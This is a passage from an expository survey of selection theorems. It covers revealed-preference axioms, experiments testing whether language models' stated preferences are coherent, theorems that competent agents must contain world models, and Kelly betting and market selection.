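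An agent that cares about never telling a lie cares about how an outcome is reached. Anyone who predicts that a future system will pursue distant outcomes must first argue, from how developers build and train it, that its preferences will concern those outcomes.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turned a similar restriction into a measurement. They call a reward function sparse if only some states or transitions carry a significant reward. One version of their measure compares two ways in which a policy π might have arisen:

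G(π) = P(π | near-optimal for a random sparse reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them, assigned random policies to the other half, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The best clue was how often a policy stayed put, which random policies did more. This fits the toy theorem, where always staying put is the simplest example of a policy with no nontrivial goal.

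Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from one random token per text, some from ten, and some from every token. A classifier could tell these versions apart by their internal activations, even on a different set of problems. This is weaker evidence about goals, because learning from one token per text makes feedback sparse but doesn't give the model a distant outcome to pursue.

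### Revealed preference in economics

Economists have studied what choices reveal for much longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) begins the history with Paul Samuelson's 1938 weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids direct contradictions between two purchases. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 also covers chains of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the exact condition under which a finite list of purchases fits a utility function. This condition is now called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

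Suppose that a shopper makes these two purchases:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and spent another $2 on fruit. If she always wants more fruit, she must strictly prefer the first basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 shows that she strictly prefers the second. GARP rules out this contradiction and longer ones. It requires that if a chain of purchases reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then A must have cost at least as much as B when she bought B. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits a utility function that is continuous, concave and increasing in every good.

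In Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966), a menu can be any set of options, without prices or budgets, and the agent may be willing to choose several of them. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains that a preference relation can account for the choices if and only if they satisfy Richter's congruence axiom. Roughly, the axiom means that if a chain of choices reveals X to be at least as good as Y, an agent willing to choose Y from a menu that includes X must also be willing to choose X.

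The toy theorem is closely related to these results. At each state and time, the agent has a menu of the final states it can still reach, and the policy picks one. The policy is optimal if and only if every pick is among the best on its menu. This framing removes the need for dynamic programming and leaves a question about menus of the kind that Richter answered.

The main difference is how the theorems treat ties. If the agent in the table is willing to choose only what the second policy picks, its choices violate Richter's axiom and no ranking fits them. Wentworth and Lorell let a policy pick arbitrarily among equally good final states, so complete indifference fits any behaviour, and they ask when it is the only ranking that fits. Afriat also allows ties, but he excludes complete indifference by assuming that the shopper wants more. This assumption makes some comparisons strict, so a cycle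 becomes a contradiction instead of only showing that several things are equally good.

The toy theorem therefore restates an old result with a looser standard of success. It adds a useful interpretation in which the menus come from the agent's situation, so nobody has to offer the agent a trade. But like Houthakker's, Richter's and Afriat's theorems, it yields neither probabilities nor expected utility. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) later moved in that direction with a version of Afriat's theorem that also covers choices between lotteries and between plans that depend on uncertain events.

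### From theorems to tests

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank infinitely many acts, and no experiment can elicit such a ranking. The revealed-preference theorems need only a finite list of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using them to evaluate language models, and perhaps to train them. A tester would give the model invented choice problems and check its answers against one another, without having to know which answers are right. Because the theorems' conditions are both necessary and sufficient, answers that pass cannot fail any other test of the same standard. The paper suggests three tests, each with a penalty that is zero when the answers are consistent.

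The first applies de Finetti's theorem on Dutch books. The model gives probabilities for logically related events, and the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee, as a fraction of the total size of the bets. A forecaster who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each would lose 10 cents per dollar of prizes on the tickets she buys.

The second test applies Afriat's theorem to the way a model spends imaginary budgets. The penalty is the fraction by which we must shrink the budgets, when we work out what else the model could have bought, to remove the contradictions. When the shopper bought each basket, the other would have cost 80 per cent of what she spent, so the budgets must shrink to 0.8 of their size and the penalty is 0.2. The measure can miss a violation if some alternative would have cost exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that random prices avoid this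 with probability 1.

The third test concerns beliefs and tastes together, and uses a condition that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Suppose that an investor can buy claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 60 cents | 30 cents | 4 | 2 |
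| $15 | 30 cents | 60 cents | 10 | 20 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the investor could not have afforded the second portfolio with the first budget. But if she maximizes expected utility and does not seek risk, she will buy more of a claim that costs twice as much only if she thinks it at least twice as likely to pay. To make the first purchase, she must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, and to make the second, she must think dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. Echenique and Saito's condition rules out conflicts of this kind, and a finite set of such purchases satisfies it if and only if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function explain them all.

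Andrews found no case of anyone running this third test on a language model, but he reports a test of the second kind. Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 allocate budgets in four domains, including food and investment. Its average score was above 0.997 out of 1, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. Each task, however, involved only two goods. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* notes that with two goods GARP is equivalent to the weak axiom, so any inconsistent set of choices includes two purchases that conflict with each other. Such an experiment can't detect a model whose choices conflict only in a cycle of three or more.

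It is also unclear which of a language model's answers should be consistent with each other. The theorems assume a single agent, but a language model can play many roles. Andrews would assign one role to each batch of questions and count it as a violation if rewording a question changed the answer. He also stresses that a model could pass every test and still have terrible goals or absurd beliefs.

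### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had already asked whether one utility function could describe a language model's preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders.

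Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome. To allow for changeable answers, they let the utility of outcome x vary at random around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², which gives

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for instance, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

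The fit improved as models became larger. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin-flipping. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different wording and labels, and when asked in the middle of a programming task.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. This was not guaranteed, because the utilities come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities match choices between gambles by construction. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

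The evidence for completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively a model chose, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. Because they averaged over both orders, a model that always answers "A" would look exactly indifferent. Other researchers use "completeness" to mean something else. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests it by asking each question twice with the options swapped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer, which is always below 1 if the model samples from all possible tokens. None of these tests slightly improves one of the options, which is necessary to test for gaps.

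Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options in this way, though their aim was to find contradictions. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. If a model prefers an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, its preferences are cyclic.

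On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 before fine-tuning to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The models could identify which versions were better, since they chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3 per cent of the time.

The standard is strict, because a curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If falls occurred independently, a chance of about 8 per cent at each step would produce the average score. The results also do not contradict the low rate of cycles in the earlier experiment. Most randomly chosen outcomes differ greatly in value and are easy to rank, whereas neighbouring versions of one outcome are nearly equal in value.

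Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves coherence and that size does not reliably do so. With reasoning switched on, the share of curves that never fell rose for all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear upward trend, without reasoning | Clear upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
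| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The last two columns suggest that some of the gain may come from models reacting less to the improvements. A flat curve never falls, so a model that ignores the improvements gets full marks, and clear upward trends became rarer. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of clear trends, 58 per cent. Reasoning lowered the score of one model, the fine-tuned GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The evidence that size does not guarantee coherence is firmer, as Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

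Coherence also varied by subject. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 100 per cent on outcomes about life and species but 47 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the texts they learned from. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found similar variation when it gave five models 12 sets of short moral cases that varied in severity and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but in only 8 did the model also apply the ranking decisively, with probabilities of at least 90 per cent. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of the 12 sets.

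Tests of the axioms for gambles face a different difficulty. To test continuity and independence, *Sparks of Rationality* instructs the model to maximize money, because the tester needs to know in advance which lottery is better. Passing shows that the model can pursue an assigned goal consistently, but it reveals little about whether the model's own preferences, if it has any, satisfy the two axioms.

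Even a model that answers consistently may not act on those answers elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models outcomes they had ranked highly as rewards for good work. In every task, every model did no better work for these rewards than for outcomes it had ranked low or for no reward at all. Perhaps the models did not expect to receive what the prompt promised. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns how a policy steers towards outcomes, while Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on what models said they would prefer. Zhou and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat these stated preferences as evidence of how a model steers.

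## World models derived from performance

Some selection theorems start from how well an agent performs rather than from whether its choices are consistent with one another. An early and influential example is the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title implies. Conant and Ashby showed that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible always takes the same action in the same state. They called this assignment of actions to states a model of the environment.

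But the same action can be assigned to every state. Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a room at a steady temperature, and the room stays at 20 °C in any weather as long as the window is shut. Always keeping the window shut then regulates the temperature perfectly. By Conant and Ashby's standard, this rule is a model of the weather, although nobody could use it to predict the weather. Wentworth tried to repair the result with his Gooder Regulator theorem. Richens and colleagues also tried, by requiring a model to predict something.

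### Goals with several steps

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. A world model is an approximation of these transition probabilities. Anyone with an accurate world model could simulate what would happen under any plan.

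The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences and call the number of sub-goals in a sequence its depth. They also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps, each of which must have the right result, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

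The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action without randomizing. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. This limits the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable performance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's preferences, training or design.

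### Actions as bets

To see how an observer can extract a probability from such an agent, suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability p and then closes again. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It beeps first, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens at most k times.
- It flashes a light first, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens more than k times.

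There is no deadline. After the first action, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing it, so its chance of success depends on p alone. Its first action is therefore a bet on how often the door will open. If p is 0.3, the chances are:

| k | Wins if it beeped (at most k) | Wins if it flashed (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
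| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best agent flashes when k is 0, 1 or 2 and beeps from 3 onwards. An observer who gives it each of these goals sees the switch at 3 out of 10 and estimates p as 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same place, because beeping at k = 2 would give it a 0.38 chance of success, less than 90 per cent of the 0.62 chance from flashing. With δ = 0.4, beeping at k = 2 would be good enough, so the observer might estimate p as 0.2.

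The general proof works the same way. Let X be the number of times the door opens in N pushes, and let k* be the lowest threshold at which the agent beeps. The agent beeped at k* and flashed at k* − 1, and both bets must have been good enough, so P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.47 for δ = 0.1. This means k* can't be far out in either tail. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number falls far from its mean, k* is within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean, Np.

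Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate of p. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first action adds one more, so N pushes make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Writing P for the transition probability, Richens and colleagues obtain

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 (25 pushes) and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the observer's estimate must be between about 0.39 and 0.61. Halving this bound requires goals about four times as deep. Greater depth can also offset poor performance. An agent that achieves goals of depth 451 only a tenth as often as the best agent (δ = 0.9) has the same bound.

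The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, with the same n and δ, the error can be as large as 0.021, so the agent may act as though the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to use an extracted model to check an agent's plans for unlikely disasters.

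The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only the either-or goals, which are a tiny fraction of them. Even these are complicated. A door can open at most three times in ten pushes in 176 different orders, and the goal lists each one as a separate alternative. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with two alternatives are enough. For example, the robot may bet that the door will open on the next push, or that it will stay shut for the next m pushes. If p is 0.2, the chances are 0.2 for the first bet and 0.8^m for the second. The best agent bets on the door staying shut for m = 7, where the chance is 0.21, but not for m = 8, where it is 0.17. An observer can infer from this switch alone that p is between 0.188 and 0.204. With a full set of such goals, the error shrinks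 roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The method used only the agents' policies.

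Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the method still worked. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 100 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but increasing it further to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031. Most of the error at that depth probably came from what the agents had learned.

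These agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan, so it already contained a model. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method, even for agents that violate the theorem's assumptions, but it provides no independent evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

### Agents with one-step goals

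The bound is trivial for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could improve it for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. To be optimal, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to each set of target states, not how likely it is to do so. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every policy is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer who sees an optimal policy can't rule out any value for any of them.

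Such an agent may still need some information about its environment. If it goes left rather than right to reach its charging station, an observer who knows the agent is optimal learns that left is at least as likely to lead there. This excludes half of the possible combinations of the two probabilities, though it doesn't limit either one by itself.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information an optimal policy carries about its environment. Their agent maximizes a single reward function, which can be any non-constant function of the states. An observer who starts with a uniform distribution over all possible environments and then learns which policy is optimal gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. This holds even if only the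 next step counts, provided that the agent might start in any state.

The proof depends on symmetry between the actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping action labels turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/5²⁰ of the original set, a gain of about 46 bits. That is little information about an environment with 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

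A policy that takes the same action in every state, such as always shutting the window, provides the same 46 bits as any other policy if the observer knows it is optimal. So the figure measures what an observer can infer from a policy and the knowledge that it is optimal, not how much the agent stores.

### Average performance and random choices

Richens and colleagues require the agent to meet the same standard on every goal and never to randomize. Randomizing can replace knowledge. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to beep or flash makes the better bet half the time, so its failure rate on an either-or goal is at most one half, even if it doesn't know how often the door opens. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomize, but only for δ below one half and with a weaker bound. In the case worked above, with P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.105 to about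 0.19.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices and requires the agent to do well only on average. Nayebi calls the results "selection theorems", after Wentworth. They depend on a short calculation about a single bet. Suppose the better option wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, it wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. As a fraction of the best achievable chance, its regret is

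δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, the factor after w is 2/3, so a regret of 0.1 means that the agent picks the worse option 15 per cent of the time. With a margin of 0.02, an agent that *always* picked the worse option would have a regret of only 0.077. Low regret is therefore strong evidence of how the agent chooses when margins are large, but almost no evidence of how it chooses when bets are close to even.

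Nayebi applies this to the either-or goals, averaging over every transition and every threshold k. This gives an upper bound on the average error of the recovered model, but a much looser one than the bound for agents that do well on every goal. With an average regret of 0.1 and 25 attempts, the bound is at least about 0.48, while guessing 0.5 for every probability guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Nayebi notes that the proof uses an inequality that can be loose when there are few attempts.

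Under Richens and colleagues' assumption, the error goes to zero as goals get deeper, for any δ below 1. Under Nayebi's weaker assumption, part of the error bound depends only on the average regret, so deeper goals don't reduce it. Some such remainder is unavoidable, because an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about a few of the transitions. Nayebi's assumption is more plausible for a real system, but it supports a less detailed conclusion.

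### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't observe the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent places its bet and then wanders at random until it has happened to push the door often enough. It may never find out whether it has won, but it must have the right probability to choose the better bet. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to what the agent *observes*, an optimal agent need not know the hidden dynamics. The theorem might also be false if the agent is penalized for taking a long time, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the door.

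Nayebi instead asks what the agent must be able to predict about its own observations. A test is a series of actions and a set of possible observations, such as pushing the door three times and seeing it open at least once. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed and then carries out the actions. If the average regret is 0.1 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent puts an average probability of at most 0.3 on the wrong bet in those tests.

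The same calculation shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot faces a shut door after seeing somebody unlock it, and on another occasion after seeing somebody lock it. The lock is unreliable, so the door opens with probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The robot's current view is the same both times. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must use the same mixture of bets in both cases, and its average regret is 1/3 whatever that mixture is. A robot with lower average regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes them.

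These bets show only whether a test is more likely to succeed than to fail. Nayebi gives an example in which a hidden event, with probability r, determines at the outset whether the agent will see only zeros or only ones. For every test, the best bet is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability itself, we have to offer the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. A competent agent switches to the lottery once the chance of winning it exceeds the test's true probability. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For K = 10 and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

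### Causal models

Two of the same researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, published a forerunner of these results in 2024. As Richens and colleagues summarize it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model. The later theorem concerns an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment, which requires strictly less knowledge.

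For example, suppose the state records whether it is raining and whether the street is wet. The transition probabilities determine how often the two occur together after each action, but they fit equally well whether rain wets the street or a wet street causes rain. An agent that plans with those probabilities can achieve its goals without knowing which is true. It needs to know which causes which only if somebody changes the environment, say by hosing the street every morning.

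Nayebi adds that both theorems concern the effects of actions, and that even a perfect account of these effects leaves some causal questions open. Imagine two machines that each release a red or a blue ball with equal probability, whichever way we pull a lever. The lever doesn't affect the colour in the first machine, but in the second, pulling it right instead of left reverses the colour. Suppose we pull left and get a red ball. If we had pulled right, the ball would still have been red from the first machine but blue from the second. No record of how often each action produces each colour can distinguish the two machines.

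### The contrast with Savage

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from behaviour. For Richens and colleagues, the difference is that Savage's probabilities are beliefs we attribute to an agent because they fit its preferences, and they need not match anything in the world. The man making the omelet could be certain that a rotten egg is good and still satisfy every postulate. The assumption of competence rules out a robot that is equally wrong about the sticky door, because it would lose its bets.

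To illustrate the difference, Richens and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function to a purely random policy, although acting at random requires no knowledge. The example doesn't quite fit Savage's theorem, which requires a ranking of all acts and assumes that the agent prefers some outcome to another. A policy doesn't provide such a ranking, and if an agent acts at random because it is indifferent between all outcomes, every set of probabilities fits its behaviour. The deluded cook is a better illustration because his preferences determine a unique but false set of probabilities.

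The methods are similar, since Nayebi's lotteries serve the same purpose as the bets Savage used to measure the probability of rain. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of their theorem in which the agent comes close to the best achievable performance *according to its own model* of the world, accurate or not. The same method, with the same error bound, then lets an observer recover the agent's beliefs. They suggest that this could serve as a representation theorem with weaker assumptions than Savage's, since the agent may be imperfectly consistent and need not rank every act. However, the variant assumes that the agent has a model, whereas Savage derived one from preferences. The main theorem therefore differs from Savage's mostly in its premise, which measures success by what actually happens.

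The stronger premise requires the observer to specify what counts as success. Richens and colleagues start with the goals and, unlike Savage, derive no utility function. They compare their result with planning, which finds a policy given the environment and the goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal given the environment and the policy. They use the goal and the policy to find the environment. The theorem applies equally to a robot that is good at the door bets even if it has cyclic preferences about everything else, or no preferences beyond doing what it is told.

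### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. In principle, the policy could be a huge table that lists the right first action for every goal. An observer could work out the door's probability by finding where the entries change from "flash" to "beep", even though the robot never calculates it. Whatever produced the table must have had that information, and in this sense the theorem limits what any training process can do without learning about the environment.

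Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, look for world models more directly by examining a network's activations. Their methods can find knowledge that an agent fails to act on because it plans badly, which a method based on behaviour might miss. But Richens and colleagues' method needs no access to the network and doesn't have to be fitted to each new agent.

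They conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, so training agents without an explicit model doesn't let developers avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. They add that training an agent to generalize widely is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Both claims depend on what "general" means. Harwood and colleagues object that the required goals are unnatural, and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The door example supports this objection, since the robot can do well only by answering what is in effect a question about p.

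A goal's depth alone doesn't make a model necessary. Suppose the goal is to visit a hundred places in order, starting with the kitchen, the hall and the charging station, with no deadline. If every state remains reachable, a robot that moves at random and knows nothing about its environment will succeed with probability 1. An agent needs that knowledge only when it must commit to one uncertain course of action over another. Real tasks often involve such choices, as the maintenance robot's does, but they rarely cover every transition.

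Nayebi makes explicit that the only distinctions an agent has to draw are those its tasks test. Some of the paper's further results follow from choosing the tasks accordingly. If tests come in several blocks, for example, low regret requires the agent's memory to preserve the distinctions that matter in each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but a single undivided memory that preserved all these distinctions would also satisfy the theorem. Two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests also have memories that match up to relabelling, provided that neither memory preserves distinctions beyond those the tests require.

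The assumption that every state remains reachable also excludes irreversible changes, which are much of what matters in practice. The door bets can be settled because the robot can push the door as often as it likes. A robot that might smash a vase or destroy itself can't repeat the attempt 25 times to settle a bet, so neither theorem determines what it must know about events that can happen only once.

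## Betting, markets and evolution as selection processes

None of the theorems discussed so far includes a selection process. Researchers in gambling, finance and biology have modelled such processes, so we can see which agents remain after many rounds and whether they maximize expected utility.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a bettor can stake money, as often as she likes, on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The bet pays even money, so if she stakes $10 on heads she either gains or loses $10. She stakes the same fraction f of her wealth in every round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run she wins about 60 per cent of the rounds, so the average growth of the logarithm of her wealth per round approaches

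g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2, where growth is fastest. Here are three bettors who start with $100:

| Fraction staked | Change in expected wealth per round | Change in log wealth per round | Wealth after 60 wins in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4% | +0.020 | $749 |
| 0.5 | +10% | −0.034 | $3.34 |
| 1 | +20% | Ruin at the first loss | Nothing |

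The second bettor's expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $1.4 million, but nearly all of that comes from a few extremely lucky sequences. To overtake the first bettor, she must win more than 67.8 per cent of the rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of that is less than one in a million.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the rule of betting for the fastest growth to a 1956 paper by John Kelly. *Selection Theorems* lists the rule among existing results. A bettor who maximized the expected logarithm of her wealth in each round would also stake 0.2 of her wealth, because g(f) is her expected gain in utility. The long-run survivor therefore acts like an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility, whatever she wants the money for.

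The betting process determines that function, because winnings multiply wealth. If bettors could borrow but could stake no more than $1 per round, gains would add rather than multiply, and the average gain per round would approach the expected gain. The most successful bettor would always stake the full dollar, like someone whose utility is the amount of money they have.

In the original game, each extra dollar staked raises expected wealth by 20 cents, so a bettor with that utility function stakes everything and is eventually ruined. A more cautious bettor, whose utility is −1/wealth, stakes about 0.10 of her wealth. Her log wealth grows by 0.015 a round, more slowly than the Kelly bettor's, so her wealth becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the Kelly bettor's. Both bettors satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but lose to the Kelly bettor, so although the winner can be shown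 to maximize expected utility, maximizing it is not enough to win.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1971 to turning the rule into advice for everyone. The Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than somebody who bets differently, but it does not follow that everyone should prefer her prospects. Take the cautious bettor again. If she adopts the Kelly stake, each round multiplies the expected value of 1/wealth by

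0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

Her expected utility therefore never changes. She finds a thousand rounds at the Kelly stake exactly as good as not betting, because she gives so much weight to the rare sequences that leave her poor. She has the odds right and is thinking far enough ahead.

Blume and Easley report a similar result about firms by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected discounted value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve in the business, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that retain more of their earnings can last indefinitely. The bankrupt firm's policy was still the best one for its owners' purposes. Competition can thus eliminate agents that have done nothing wrong by their own standards, whereas step 2 of the coherence argument relies on competition to eliminate agents that fail by their own standards.

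### Markets and accurate beliefs

The odds in Kelly's model are fixed, but in a market they depend on who is trading. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition leaves only those who act as if they were rational. Alchian added that survivors need only be better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf."

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates the process with a simple market. Suppose the chance of rain each day is 0.6, regardless of earlier weather. Ada believes the chance is 0.6 and Ben believes it is 0.8. Each day they can buy claims that pay $1 if it rains the next day and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. Both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so they save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their savings between the claims in proportion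 to their beliefs.

The price of a rain claim, as a share of the combined price of the two claims, is then the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If they start equally rich, it is 0.7. Rain multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The average growth of the logarithm of this ratio is

0.6 ln 0.75 + 0.4 ln 2 ≈ 0.105.

After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, Ada is about 35,000 times as rich as Ben, and the price of a rain claim is almost exactly 0.6.

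The wealth shares change as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. A statistician who began by giving each trader's belief a probability of one half would give Ada's belief a probability of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, after one rainy day, which is also Ada's share of the wealth by then. Prices therefore match a Bayesian's predictions, although neither trader ever changes their beliefs.

The process favours the trader with the best beliefs, which need not make prices more accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, which extends this line of work, observes that selecting the most accurate trader removes the benefit of averaging opposite errors. For example, if the true chance were 0.6 and Ada believed 0.5 and Ben 0.7, the price would start at 0.6, exactly right. Ada's belief is slightly more accurate than Ben's when measured by average loss in log wealth compared with a trader who knows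 the true chance. She loses 0.0201 a day and Ben loses 0.0226, so the price would drift from 0.6 to 0.5.

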